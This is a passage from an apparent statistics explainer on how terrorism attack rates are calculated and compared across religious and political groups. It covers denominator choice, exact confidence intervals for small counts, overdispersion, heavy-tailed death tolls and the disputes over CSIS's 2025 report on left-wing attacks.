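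A rate is legitimate as long as its author states the denominator, but people can still disagree about which rate matters. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That works for an insurer with millions of customers, but it is hard to apply to terrorism, where a narrow class soon contains one attacker or none. It also doesn't always identify a single class, since "Muslim Texans" and "Muslim veterans" are both narrower than "Muslims" and neither contains the other. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for one individual. Such methods need many outcomes, and Nowrasteh's list has only 208 killers in half a century.

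### The same attacks over different populations

Rose Hadshar (2022), in *How big are risks from non-state actors?*, calculated attack rates for 17 populations to get a rough idea of how many people might one day use dangerous new technology to do great harm. For each population, she divided the average number of attacks a year in the GTD from 2010 to 2019 by an estimate of the population's size. These are six of her results, with the figures used to calculate them.

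| Group | Who counts as a member | Members | Attacks a year | Attacks a year per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Irish nationalists | People who call themselves nationalists | 434,000 | 24.7 | 57 |
| US radical Muslims | Muslims who think suicide bombing is sometimes justified | 179,000 | 4.2 | 23 |
| US Muslims | All Muslims | 2.55 million | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| The West | All residents | 906 million | 274 | 0.30 |
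| US radical right | Republicans who think political violence is sometimes justified | 77.4 million | 16.4 | 0.21 |
| US radical left | Democrats who think the same | 57.5 million | 2.2 | 0.04 |

The Western average is about 0.33 attacks per million people a year. The world average, which includes countries at war, is 1.45 per million. The rate for US Muslims is nearly six times the Western average but close to the world average.

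The two rows for American Muslims use the same number of attacks, 4.2 a year, but different populations. Hadshar divided first by all American Muslims, which gave 1.7 attacks per million people, and then by the 7 per cent who thought suicide bombing sometimes justified, which gave 23. Her appendix also gives the number who thought it often justified, 25,500. Dividing the same 4.2 attacks by that number would give 165 per million.

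Dividing this way assumes that people in the smaller group carried out all the attacks. The correct formula is

subgroup's rate = fraction of the attacks by the subgroup × all attacks / subgroup's size.

Hadshar's rate of 23 per million is correct only if people who think bombing is justified carried out all of the attacks. If they carried out half, their rate was about 12 per million, and if they carried out only 7 per cent, it was 1.7, the same as for other Muslims. A high share is a reasonable guess, since most people who bomb for a cause presumably think bombing is justified. But the GTD doesn't record what attackers would have told a pollster, so 23 is an upper limit.

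In Northern Ireland, a more extreme-sounding definition can give a larger group. A larger share of people expressed sympathy with republican violence in a 2007 survey than called themselves nationalists in surveys over the following decade. Dividing by the 566,000 sympathisers gives 44 attacks per million, compared with 57 for nationalists. Dividing by the 94,300 who had "a lot of sympathy" gives 262.

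Changing the denominator can also affect how two groups compare. The appendices of *How big are risks from non-state actors?* list several possible sizes for the left and the right in each country, and the rates below use those sizes.

| Denominator | Right, attacks per million | Left, attacks per million | Right's rate divided by left's |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: think political violence is sometimes justified | 0.21 | 0.04 | 5.5 |
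| US: "Faith and Flag Conservatives" and "Progressive Left" (Pew) | 0.49 | 0.11 | 4.5 |
| US: "devoted conservatives" and "progressive activists" (Hidden Tribes) | 0.82 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| UK: describe themselves as right-wing or left-wing | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 |
| UK: vote for far-right or far-left parties | 21 | 67 | 0.3 |

In the United States the right has the higher rate whichever pair of populations the analyst uses, but the gap varies by a factor of two. In Britain the left has the higher rate. Far-right parties other than those founded to take Britain out of the EU averaged 171,000 votes at the four general elections from 2010 to 2019, and small far-left parties averaged 26,800, so each left-wing attack adds more to its side's rate. This is weak evidence about which side is more violent, because several of the left-wing attackers on Hadshar's list were anarchists, who tend not to vote, and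 plenty of people on the far left vote Labour.

Hadshar warned against treating her table as a ranking. She asked whether Muslims who approve of some suicide bombings are comparable to vegans or environmentalists, two other groups in the table. She had picked the groups she knew most about and could find data for. Some group sizes came from a single survey or from the wrong years. She also noted that the GTD misses some attacks and that calling someone a terrorist is a political act. She suspected that her two radical Muslim groups were more extreme than the others. Because Islamist terrorism is so politicised, she thought, moderate Muslims are less likely to tell a pollster that suicide bombing is sometimes justified than moderate Democrats are to say that political violence is.

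The estimate of 77.4 million people on the radical right supports that suspicion. It is larger than the number of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2020, and adding the radical left would bring the total to more than half of American adults. Some of the survey questions used for the estimate asked whether violence against the government could ever be justified, which someone might answer with the American Revolution in mind. The table first labeled these groups the "US right" and "US left", and Hadshar added the word "radical" after a reader objected.

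Hadshar's figure of 0.1 attacks per million American vegans appears to be a mistake. Her appendix lists 0.8 attacks a year by environmental and animal-rights extremists and a million vegans, which gives 0.8 per million. The figure of 0.1 fits vegetarians. With the corrected figure, vegans would have nearly four times the attack rate of the radical right. This calculation is the same as for every other group in the table, but few people would conclude from it that vegans are dangerous, and nobody has checked whether the attackers were vegan.

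Even so, attacks are rare in every group under any of these denominators, which is Hadshar's main point. At 23 per million, there is one attack a year for every 43,000 people who think suicide bombing is sometimes justified.

### People already known as extremists

Another approach is to divide by the number of people whom courts, police or journalists have already linked to extremism. *A comparison of political violence by left-wing, right-wing and Islamist extremists* (Jasko, LaFree and colleagues, 2022) does this with the Profiles of Individual Radicalization in the United States (PIRUS) dataset. PIRUS includes only people who radicalised mainly in the United States, whose crimes are clearly linked to their ideology, and who meet at least one further condition, such as an arrest for an ideologically motivated offence or membership of a designated terrorist organisation.

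The sample had 1,563 people who came to public attention between 1948 and 2018, of whom 59 per cent were right-wing, 23 per cent left-wing and 18 per cent Islamist. The outcome was whether a person had been violent, including through failed plots to kill or injure someone. Vandalism, illegal protest, fraud and arson planned so that nobody would be hurt counted as non-violent. The probability of violence was 0.33 for left-wing extremists, 0.61 for right-wing extremists and 0.62 for Islamists, with no statistically significant difference between the last two. The left-wing figure remained lower when the researchers controlled for age, sex, education, criminal record, military service and decade, although they had to estimate many missing values, including the education of 968 of the 1,563 people.

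These are probabilities of violence given that someone is already a known extremist. A simple product connects them with a group's rate:

attackers / members = (known extremists / members) × (attackers / known extremists).

Suppose the police in the imaginary town have files on 12 extremists in group A and 20 in group B, and all ten attackers were in those files.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
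| Members | 800 | 200 |
| Known extremists | 12 | 20 |
| Attackers | 6 | 4 |
| Attackers per 100 members | 0.75 | 2 |
| Attackers per 100 known extremists | 50 | 20 |

B has the higher attack rate per head because 10 per cent of its members are known extremists, compared with 1.5 per cent of A's. But a known extremist from A is two and a half times as likely to attack as one from B. Both rankings are correct. The rate per head measures how common attackers are in each group, while the rate per known extremist helps a police officer decide which files to read first.

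The second ranking also depends on how the police compiled the files. If they watched B more closely and picked up many people who only talked, B's proportion of attackers would fall while its rate per head stayed the same. Similarly, Jasko and colleagues think the press probably reports Islamist cases more thoroughly than others, which would add more minor cases to their data and make Islamists look less violent than they are.

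The two measures give very different results in the American sample. The percentages imply about 562 violent right-wing extremists, 171 violent Islamists and 121 violent left-wing extremists. Assuming that every Islamist and no right-wing extremist was Muslim, and that there were 110 non-Muslims for each Muslim, there were about 33 times as many violent Islamists per Muslim as violent right-wing extremists per non-Muslim. Yet known Islamists and known right-wing extremists were equally likely to be violent. The figure of 33 is rough because the sample spans seven decades and Muslims were a smaller part of the population in the earlier ones.

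In a second study, Jasko and colleagues used attacks as the denominator, examining whether anyone died in each of 71,979 attacks in the GTD from 1970 to 2017. The probability of a death was 0.23 for left-wing attacks, 0.35 for right-wing attacks and 0.55 for Islamist attacks. The analysis left out attacks with no identified perpetrator, which were 45 per cent of the total, and organisations with fewer than five attacks. It also left out purely nationalist and separatist organisations such as the IRA, and therefore the group with the highest rate in Hadshar's table.

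Organisations that shared an ideology differed a great deal in how likely their attacks were to kill. On the log-odds scale used by the statistical model, the average gap between Islamist and right-wing organisations was 0.84, while the standard deviation among organisations with the same ideology was about 1.2. Knowing which organisation carried out an attack is therefore more useful for predicting whether people died than knowing only the organisation's ideology.

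### Measuring a group that no census counts

In Germany, the domestic intelligence agencies publish estimates of how many extremists there are. LfV Hessen (2025), the agency for the state of Hesse, put the number there in 2024 at 12,905, which was 205 fewer than the year before. Over the same period, their offences rose from 1,881 to 2,527, or from 143 to 196 per thousand known extremists. This rate is not the share of extremists who committed an offence, since one person can commit dozens.

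The share of extremists classed as violence-oriented depends heavily on whom an agency counts, as a comparison of Saxony with Hesse shows. According to LfV Sachsen's *Kurzzusammenfassung Verfassungsschutzbericht 2025*, Saxony had about 6,550 right-wing extremists in 2025, of whom the agency considered 1,450, or 22 per cent, violence-oriented. Hesse's figure for 2024 was 935 out of 1,790, or 52 per cent, so a right-wing extremist counted in Hesse is more than twice as likely to be violence-oriented. But Saxony has about 4 million inhabitants and Hesse 6.3 million, so there is one violence-oriented right-wing extremist for every 2,800 people in Saxony and one for every 6,700 in Hesse. This is the same reversal as in the imaginary town. More than half of Saxony's total are people affiliated with political parties, and the agency acknowledges that it doesn't hold individual information on everyone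 it counts.

Surveys are the other main source. *Approval of extreme right-wing organizations and social movements* surveyed 8,620 American adults in 2022 about eight named organisations and movements. About 1.4 per cent strongly approved of them (1.0 to 1.8 per cent allowing for the margin of error), which is about 3.6 million of the country's 260 million adults. Dividing Hadshar's 16.4 right-wing attacks a year by 3.6 million people gives 4.5 attacks per million, about 21 times the rate she gets with 77.4 million.

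A small group's size is hard to measure with a survey because a few careless answers can outnumber the correct ones. If 0.5 per cent of adults belong to a group and 1 per cent of everyone else ticks that group's box by mistake, the survey estimate will be about 1.5 per cent. Dividing by that estimate makes the group's rate about a third of its true value.

People may also hide what they think. *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) tested a way to deal with this while estimating how common the supposed warning signs of terrorism are among ordinary people, and so how large the group with each sign is. It recruited 2,108 people aged 18 to 50 in Britain, the United States and Western Europe through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About a third answered sensitive questions directly. Another third saw lists of five harmless statements and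 reported only how many were true of them. The last third saw the same lists with one sensitive statement added. If the last group's average was 0.04 higher than the second group's, about 4 per cent of the last group must have counted the sensitive statement, but nobody would know which people had.

This should draw out more honest answers, but the longer lists got lower averages for 17 of the 25 sensitive items, which made the estimated share of people with the trait negative. The estimate for holding extremist views was 4.3 per cent from direct questions and minus 2.2 per cent from the lists. For contact with extremists online, the figures were 10.9 and minus 40.3 per cent. This is partly because the method is imprecise. With about 700 people in each group, the one estimate that worked as intended had a standard error of about 5 percentage points, larger than many of the shares the researchers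 were trying to measure. But chance can't explain minus 40 per cent, and the researchers used the direct answers instead.

Researchers compared the survey respondents with a dataset of 125 lone-actor terrorists. The terrorists were more likely to be unemployed and to have a criminal conviction, a diagnosed mental disorder or military experience. The respondents were more likely to have been bullied, to be under chronic stress or to have money problems, and they reported an average of 5.3 recent stressful experiences, compared with 3.2 for the terrorists. A researcher who had data only on the terrorists might have listed financial trouble as a warning sign. Nearly one in five of the respondents who answered directly had engaged with an extremist group's propaganda, so even a sign that is more common among terrorists can apply to millions of harmless people.

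Clemmow and colleagues point out that their respondents were not a representative sample and that the two datasets came from different methods. Respondents answered questions about their own lives, while the data on the terrorists came from court papers and the press. The survey asked whether someone had recently broken a promise to the respondent, but journalists rarely report that about a bomber, and the researchers could not tell an unreported experience from one that never happened. This may partly explain the terrorists' low count of stressful experiences.

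Most people who hear a statistic about terrorism don't look up the size of the group. They rely on an impression, which is often far off. When YouGov asked Americans to guess what percentage of adults belonged to each of 43 groups, the average guess was 27 per cent for Muslims (the true figure is about 1 per cent), 30 per cent for Jews (2 per cent) and 41 per cent for black Americans (12 per cent).

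*Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler explanation for such guesses than fear of minorities. When people are unsure of a proportion, they shift their estimate towards the middle of the scale, so they overestimate small groups and underestimate large ones. People make the same errors about things with no political meaning, such as the proportion of Americans who own a washing machine.

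A guess that is too high makes a group's rate look too low. Someone who knew that Muslims carried out 12.5 per cent of the American attacks from 2006 to 2015, but believed that they were 27 per cent of the population, would get a rate ratio of

(12.5 / 87.5) / (27 / 73) = 0.39,

and conclude that Muslims were less than half as likely to attack as everyone else, when the true ratio is about 16. In practice, someone who overestimates the number of Muslims may well become more afraid of them, because the rate ratio only affects people who calculate it.

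### Tests for a fair denominator

A denominator is fair if everyone in it could have been counted in the numerator and everyone in the numerator comes from it.

The numerator and denominator should cover the same territory. Hadshar noted that her rate for Northern Irish nationalists might be too high because the right denominator is arguably all Irish nationalists. If everyone in the Republic of Ireland, about 4.7 million people, were counted as a nationalist, the rate would fall from 57 to about 5. But the analyst would then have to add any republican attacks in the Republic to the numerator.

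The population figure should also come from the same period as the attacks. Hadshar counts attacks from 2010 to 2019 but divides by an average of the American Muslim population for 2007 and 2011. Using Pew's 2015 estimate of about 3.3 million lowers the rate from 1.7 to 1.3 per million. Rates also go out of date. Hadshar's data end in 2019 and those of Jasko and colleagues in 2018. McCabe reported in September 2025 that left-wing attacks in the United States had outnumbered far-right ones so far that year, for the first time in more than 30 years.

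The ages should match too. Pew asked only adults about suicide bombing, but 179,000 is 7 per cent of Muslims of all ages. Seven per cent of the roughly 1.6 million Muslim adults is about 112,000 people, which raises the rate from 23 to 37. The sexes also need checking. In the comparison by Clemmow and colleagues, 98 per cent of the terrorists were men, compared with 45 per cent of the survey respondents, so some of the differences they found may be differences between men and women.

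The hardest condition to meet is that the numerator and denominator use the same rule for who belongs to a group. The GTD's coders label attacks by the perpetrator's organisation or apparent cause, while Hadshar's group sizes come from how people describe themselves in surveys. An attacker the coders label a right-wing extremist may never have voted Republican, and would then be in the numerator but not the denominator.

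The rule for who counts as a member should also be equally strict for both groups. Hadshar's rate for radical Muslims, 23 per million, is about 110 times her rate for the radical right. But she counts only 7 per cent of Muslims as radical, while she counts 77 million people as the radical right. If the radical right included only the roughly 3.6 million adults who strongly approve of extreme right-wing organisations, its rate would be 4.5 per million. The ratio would then be about 5, or about 8 using the rate of 37 per million for Muslim adults. Even this comparison is imperfect, since approving of an organisation is different from thinking that suicide bombing is sometimes justified.

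## What a handful of attacks can show

Even with a fair denominator and careful labels, a rate ratio depends on the number of attacks, which for one group in one country is often fewer than ten. With so few attacks, the ratio can change a lot because a rifle jams, a neighbour calls the police or a man changes his mind. A confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved the ratio.

### Counting rare events

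The usual model for counts of rare events is named after the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson. It assumes that events happen independently of one another and at a steady average rate. If that rate produces λ attacks per period on average, the probability of exactly k attacks in one period is

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. Suppose that a group's members carry out four attacks per decade on average. The formula gives a 24 per cent chance of two attacks or fewer in any one decade and an 11 per cent chance of seven or more. The number of attacks could therefore more than triple from one decade to the next although nothing about the group had changed.

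The standard deviation of a Poisson count, which measures how far the count typically strays from its average λ, is the square root of λ. It is 2 for an average of 4, or half the average, and 10 for an average of 100, or a tenth of the average.

The size of the group does not appear in the formula. If each of N members independently attacks with probability q, the variance of the count (the square of its standard deviation) is Nq(1 − q). Since q is tiny, this is almost exactly Nq, the expected number of attacks. A group of 3 million and a group of 300 million with four expected attacks each therefore have equally uncertain counts. The larger group's attack rate is one hundredth of the smaller group's, but the two rates have the same uncertainty relative to their size.

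An analyst can calculate a range of plausible averages from the count alone. The lower limit of the exact 95 per cent interval is the average at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur 2.5 per cent of the time. The upper limit is the average at which a count at least as low would occur 2.5 per cent of the time. If the model holds, intervals calculated this way contain the true average at least 95 per cent of the time.

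| Attacks counted | 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 7.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |

### An interval for the rate ratio

A rate ratio involves two uncertain counts, the group's attacks and everyone else's. The exact method avoids handling them separately by taking the total as given and asking what fraction of it the group would produce. Let p be the group's share of the population and R the true rate ratio. Each attack then comes from the group with probability

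π = Rp / (Rp + 1 − p).

If there are n attacks in total, the number committed by the group follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability π. The analyst finds the exact binomial interval for π in the same way as for a Poisson average, then converts each limit into a rate ratio with the usual formula, R = [π / (1 − π)] / [p / (1 − p)].

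Suppose that a group with 1 per cent of the population carried out 2 of 10 attacks. There are 99 non-members for each member, so the group's rate per person is (2/8) × 99, or about 25, times everyone else's. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the group's share of attacks runs from 2.5 to 55.6 per cent, which puts the ratio of the rates between (0.0252 / 0.9748) × 99 = 2.6 and (0.556 / 0.444) × 99 = 124. These ten attacks are good evidence that the group's rate is above average, but they can't show whether it is three times or a hundred times everyone else's.

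If the group had carried out none of the ten attacks, the ratio would be 0, and the interval for its share would run from 0 to 30.8 per cent. The upper limit converts to a ratio of 44. Even a group with ten times everyone else's rate would be missing from 38 per cent of ten-attack lists. A list would need 368 attacks, none by the group, before the interval excluded a ratio of 1. An absence of attacks is therefore weak evidence about a small group, and campaigners who cite it as proof of a group's peacefulness make the same mistake as those who cite two attacks as proof that a group is violent.

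The same method gives intervals for the American ratios comparing Muslims and non-Muslims. Muslims carried out 17 of the 136 attacks from 2006 to 2015, and the ratio of about 16 has an interval of 9 to 26. Gherkin's figures, with 7 lethal attacks out of 26, give a ratio of 41 and an interval of 14 to 101. Both intervals are well above 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two groups. But the intervals overlap, so chance may explain part of the gap between 16 and 41.

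### When one attack leads to another

Attacks are often not independent. One cell may carry out several, a group may run a campaign, or a stranger may copy an attack in the news. The CSIS dataset includes six firebombings of anti-abortion centres and offices in the summer of 2022, around the time the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (Zoschak and Keneally, 2026) links five school attacks and seven foiled plots in 2025 to the True Crime Community, an online subculture whose members imitate earlier killers. A single event abroad can also set off several attacks. WaterISAC's security bulletin for water utilities, *(TLP:CLEAR) Center for Strategic and International Studies* (2026), reports at least four extremist attacks in the United States after American military action in Iran began in February 2026.

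Clusters like these make counts vary more than the Poisson model allows, which statisticians call overdispersion. They measure it by dividing the variance by the mean, which gives 1 for a Poisson count. If attacks always came in independent campaigns of four, the ratio would be 4, and eight attacks would provide only as much information as two independent ones.

In the example with ten attacks, suppose the same cell carried out both of the group's attacks. Counting them as one event leaves the group with 1 of 9 events. The ratio falls from 25 to about 12, and its interval runs from 0.3 to 92. Because the interval includes 1, the list no longer shows that the group's rate is above average.

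When nobody knows which attacks are connected, a common approximation is to multiply the interval's width on a logarithmic scale by the square root of the overdispersion. If the 136 American attacks had an overdispersion of 4, the interval for the ratio of 16 would widen from 9–26 to roughly 5–46. Another option is to replace the Poisson model with a negative binomial one, whose extra parameter lets the variance exceed the mean. But estimating that parameter requires counts from many periods, which a short list of attacks doesn't provide.

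Yearly counts can vary greatly. HSToday's *The Left-Wing Threat*, an analysis of the PIRUS dataset of American extremists, found that 100 of the 234 far-left people who entered the data from 2015 to 2022 did so in 2020. Even if the other 134 had been spread evenly over the remaining seven years, the variance of the yearly counts would be about 28 times their mean. These counts probably vary more than counts of attacks would, because they are counts of people, many of whom may have come to notice through the same protests.

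### Why deaths are less stable than attacks

Deaths are clustered too, because one attack can kill dozens of people. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, studied 9,101 fatal attacks around the world from 1968 to 2006. The attacks killed an average of 4.35 people, with a standard deviation of 31.58. The deadliest, at the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749 people, about 7 per cent of all the deaths.

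Clauset and his co-authors found that the deadliest attacks, those that killed at least 12 people, follow a power law:

P(x) ∝ x^(−α), with α about 2.4.

Under this law, attacks that kill at least ten times as many people are about 24 times rarer, whatever the starting number. Under a normal distribution, or bell curve, they would be almost impossibly rare. Distributions in which extreme values are this common are called heavy-tailed. The fitted law implies that a list of this length has about a one in four chance of including an attack as deadly as the one on the World Trade Center. The researchers therefore argue that such attacks need no separate statistical explanation. They tested only one alternative, the log-normal distribution, and other heavy-tailed curves might fit equally well. They also assumed that attacks are independent when fitting the curve, although they acknowledge that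 many are correlated.

With a heavy tail, the average settles very slowly as attacks accumulate. The standard error of an average, which measures how far it is likely to be from the true value, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of cases. With a standard deviation of 31.58, a group with 20 fatal attacks would have a standard error of 31.58 / √20, or about 7 deaths, which is more than the average itself. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the average would take more than 5,000 fatal attacks. Even these figures are optimistic, because for a power law with α below 3 the standard deviation has no fixed value and tends to grow with the data.

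Treating each death as a separate event gives an interval that is far too narrow. Jihadists caused 26 of the 74 deaths in Gherkin's figures, which gives a ratio of 60 and an interval of 35 to 98. The 26 lethal attacks that caused the 74 deaths give a wider interval, 14 to 101. Adding one more attack, San Bernardino, with 14 deaths, moved the ratio to 92, almost to the upper limit of 98.

CSIS attributes 112 deaths from 2016 to mid-2025 to right-wing attackers, 82 to jihadists and 13 to left-wing attackers. The massacres in Pittsburgh, El Paso and Buffalo account for 44 of the 112, and one gunman at an Orlando nightclub killed 49 of the 82. Ten of the 13 people killed by left-wing attackers were police officers shot in ambushes. Right-wing attackers killed 8.6 times as many people as left-wing attackers and carried out 4.3 times as many attacks (152 against 35, according to HSToday), with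 an interval of about 3 to 6 for the ratio of attacks. Both measures are higher for the right over the decade, but one very deadly attack would change the ratio of deaths much more than the ratio of attacks. Nowrasteh's shares of deaths by ideology are unstable for the same reason, and they change greatly when 9/11 and Oklahoma City are excluded.

### The CSIS report on left-wing attacks

The CSIS report that McCabe wrote with Daniel Byman came out on 25 September 2025, fifteen days after Charlie Kirk's murder. It found that left-wing attacks and plots in the United States outnumbered right-wing ones in the first half of 2025, for the first time in more than 30 years. Its dataset covered 750 incidents from January 1994 to 4 July 2025. The report defined terrorism as premeditated violence, or the threat of it, by non-state actors who want to achieve political goals through a broad psychological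 impact.

The left-wing category included violence motivated by anti-capitalism, black nationalism, anarchism, anti-fascism, environmental causes, animal rights or support for LGBTQ+ rights. The right-wing category included violence motivated by white supremacy, misogyny, opposition to abortion, the QAnon conspiracy theory or hatred based on sexuality. Attacks on the government could go in either category, depending on whether the attacker saw the government as a tool of social injustice or as a tyranny over individuals. Attacks on political opponents could also go in either, depending on which side the opponents were on.

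| Period | Left-wing incidents | Right-wing incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–2000 | 0.6 a year | 21 a year |
| 2001–2010 | 1.3 a year | 7 a year |
| 2011–2024 | 4.0 a year (2016–2024 only) | 20 a year |
| 1 January to 4 July 2025 | 5 in total | 1 in total |

The five left-wing incidents included an arson attack on the Republican Party's headquarters in New Mexico and an armed attack on an immigration detention centre in Texas. In another, police in Washington arrested Riley Jane English, who had approached them with two petrol bombs and admitted planning to kill senior officials. The only right-wing incident was the murder of the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband, together with the shooting of another legislator and his wife.

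Several critics thought that five incidents were too few to support a trend. According to Michigan Public's *A report claims left-wing terrorism is rising* (2025), Amy Cooter told NPR that five was "a really low case number", and that with so few left-wing attacks in the past, almost any increase would look like a big jump. She worried that people were already taking the figures as a forecast. She and Jensen also warned that the report could feed false narratives about political violence.

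Jacob Ware, of the Council on Foreign Relations, questioned which cases belonged on the CSIS list. He would not necessarily have counted the burning of 11 New York police cars, which CSIS included as left-wing. He thought firebombings of Tesla cars and charging stations might qualify, but CSIS had excluded more than 20 attacks on Tesla as economic vandalism. He also thought it too early to be sure of the motive for the Hortman murders. CSIS classes violence over Israel as ethno-nationalist, so it also left three attacks off the left-wing list: arson at the Pennsylvania governor's residence, the killing of two Israeli embassy employees and the firebombing of a march in Colorado.

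The exact interval supports Cooter's objection as it applies to the ranking. Five incidents against one gives a ratio of 5, with an interval of 0.6 to 236. This ratio compares numbers of incidents, not rates per head. If each incident had been equally likely to come from either side, a split at least this uneven would occur 22 per cent of the time. The next table shows the results under different rules.

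| Coding | Left | Right | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.6 to 236 |
| Without English and the police cars | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.2 to 158 |
| Also with a Wisconsin murder counted as right-wing | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.2 to 18 |
| As published, with two cases moved from left to right | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 to 7.5 |
| As published, with the three attacks over Israel counted as left-wing | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1.1 to 355 |

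In the Wisconsin case, a teenager murdered his parents in February 2025 as part of a plot that included an attack on Trump. Zoschak and Keneally classed it as white supremacist. If CSIS had done the same and had left out the two disputed left-wing cases, the left's lead would have shrunk to a single incident. Moving two cases from left to right would have produced a tie, although none of these critics proposed that. Counting the attacks over Israel as left-wing would have made the lead statistically significant, and adding the Tesla attacks would have put the left-wing total above 25.

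Byman answered that the numbers vary with legitimate differences in coding, but that the rise on the left and the fall on the right remain. The evidence for the fall is strong. At 20 right-wing incidents a year, about ten would be expected in this period, and the Poisson probability of one or none is about 1 in 2,000. But one incident in half a year is also consistent with any average up to about 11 a year, so it does not show that right-wing violence had almost ended. If the rate had returned to the 7 a year of 2001–2010, a half-year would have one incident or none about 14 per cent of the time. CSIS expected the fall to be temporary.

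The evidence for a jump in left-wing violence in 2025 is weaker. At an average of 4 incidents a year, five or more would occur in about 5 per cent of half-years. Five incidents in half a year give an interval of 3 to 23 for the annual rate. Excluding the six firebombings of 2022 from the average lowers the probability to about 3 per cent. But the firebombings show that six connected attacks can occur within one summer, which makes a half-year with five incidents less surprising.

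The longer-term rise is a separate claim. In Insight Threat Intelligence's *Is left-wing terrorism on the rise in the US?* (2025), Jessica Davis, who heads the Canadian firm, recreated the CSIS data without 2025 and found no statistically significant change over five-year or ten-year intervals. She concluded that left-wing terrorism had been stable and that the CSIS finding was premature. But 31 years contain only six five-year intervals, and a test on so few points can easily miss a real rise. CSIS's averages imply about 13 left-wing incidents in 2001–2010 and 36 in 2016–2024. The annual rate was 3.1 times as high in the later period, with an interval of 1.6 to 6.3, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise. Better records may explain some of it, since CSIS acknowledges that improved collection probably exaggerates growth over time.

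Byman and McCabe wrote in December 2025 that critics who objected to the small numbers, the coding and the risk of false equivalence "are not wrong". They accepted that a few borderline cases can change an apparent trend. They also said that reasonable people could disagree about the case of English, who turned herself in. They did not withdraw the report's findings.

The report also drew criticism from the right, this time for its long-run totals, which show far more right-wing violence. The Washington Examiner's *Top study exaggerating threat of right-wing extremism draws data from the SPLC* objected to the report's use of data from the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group that monitors the far right. Relying on a group that monitors one side more closely could inflate that side's count. CSIS also used several other databases and federal press releases, and checked incidents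 against court papers where it could.

Later data suggest that left-wing incidents continued to increase in 2025. Zoschak and Keneally, of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), counted seven incidents linked to left-wing causes that year, up from two in 2024, and three white supremacist ones, down from four. The ratio for the left-wing rise is 3.5, with an interval of 0.7 to 35, so even a full year's count is compatible with no change. Zoschak and Keneally called the increase modest, could not identify a clear motive for 32 of their 74 incidents, and cautioned that a new system for finding incidents may explain some of the overall rise. According to WaterISAC, CSIS's assessment for 2026 reports growth in left-wing attacks on immigration authorities. But CSIS has since refined its rules, and its *U.S. Terrorism Incidents Dataset* (2026) carries a warning that the current data may not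 reproduce earlier figures.

The compilers' totals for 2025 differ widely:

| Compiler | What it counts | Incidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Attacks | 40 | 31 |
| ISD | Attacks and foiled plots | 74 | 50 |
| START | Terrorist plots, including successful ones | 332 | 42 |

START reports that deaths rose from 10 in 2024 to 42 in 2025, while plots rose from 235 to 332. The New Orleans truck attack killed 14 people, which accounts for much of the rise in deaths.

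### Choosing the comparison after seeing the data

An interval is valid only if the analyst would have made the same comparison whatever the data looked like. Suppose a population has 100 groups, each with 1 per cent of the people and the same attack rate. The chance that a particular group carries out at least two of ten attacks is 0.4 per cent, but the chance that at least one of the 100 groups does so is 37 per cent, for the same reason that two people in a small crowd often share a birthday. A commentator who picks out a group because it carried out two of the attacks, and then calculates its ratio, will report 25, with an interval of 2.6 to 124, although the true ratio is 1.

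The choice of period has a similar effect. HSToday points out that far-left cases look alarming in a series that ends in 2020 and reassuring in one that treats 2020 as an outlier. The CSIS count ended on 4 July 2025, the day of the attack on the detention centre in Texas, so a count that stopped a day earlier would have had four left-wing incidents. There is no sign that CSIS chose the date for that reason. Its comparison of 2016–2024 with earlier years is more vulnerable to this problem, because the later period starts in the year when the numbers began to grow. The interval of 1.6 to 6.3 therefore somewhat overstates the evidence for a rise.

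Comparing half of 2025 with whole earlier years also makes a reversal more likely. With averages of 1.3 left-wing and 7 right-wing incidents a year, as in 2001–2010, left-wing incidents would outnumber right-wing ones by chance in about 1 in 100 full years but about 1 in 28 half-years.

Researchers can also define the categories after seeing the cases. CSIS's *Pushed to Extremes* reported that the share of attacks and plots by anarchists, anti-fascists and like-minded extremists rose from 23 per cent in 2020 to 40 per cent in 2021, when the far right accounted for 49 per cent. CSIS's 2025 report counted only about 36 left-wing incidents in the nine years to 2024, or about four a year, against roughly 20 right-wing ones a year. The two reports are hard to reconcile unless CSIS dropped many left-wing cases in between, and its 2025 rules do exclude most violence at demonstrations. An analyst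 who can choose between the two versions after seeing both could report either a left-wing surge in 2021 or no surge.

A researcher can avoid these problems by fixing the groups, the period and the coding rules in advance, or by reporting the results for every reasonable choice. Once someone has noticed a pattern, it needs testing on later attacks. The second half of 2025 was such a test for the claim about left-wing attacks, although only its last three months came after the report.

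### Whether a complete list needs an interval

Some analysts object to putting an interval around these counts. They argue that an opinion poll needs a margin of error because it surveys only part of the population, while a list of every attack in a country is not a sample. If left-wing extremists carried out five attacks and right-wing extremists carried out one, the left-wing total is higher under any probability model.

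The objection is sound for claims about the list itself. A statement that one group's members carried out more attacks per head in a given decade needs accurate counts and a good denominator, but not a confidence interval. Pape defended his list of suicide attacks in a similar way. But a complete list does not guarantee that claims going beyond it are correct.

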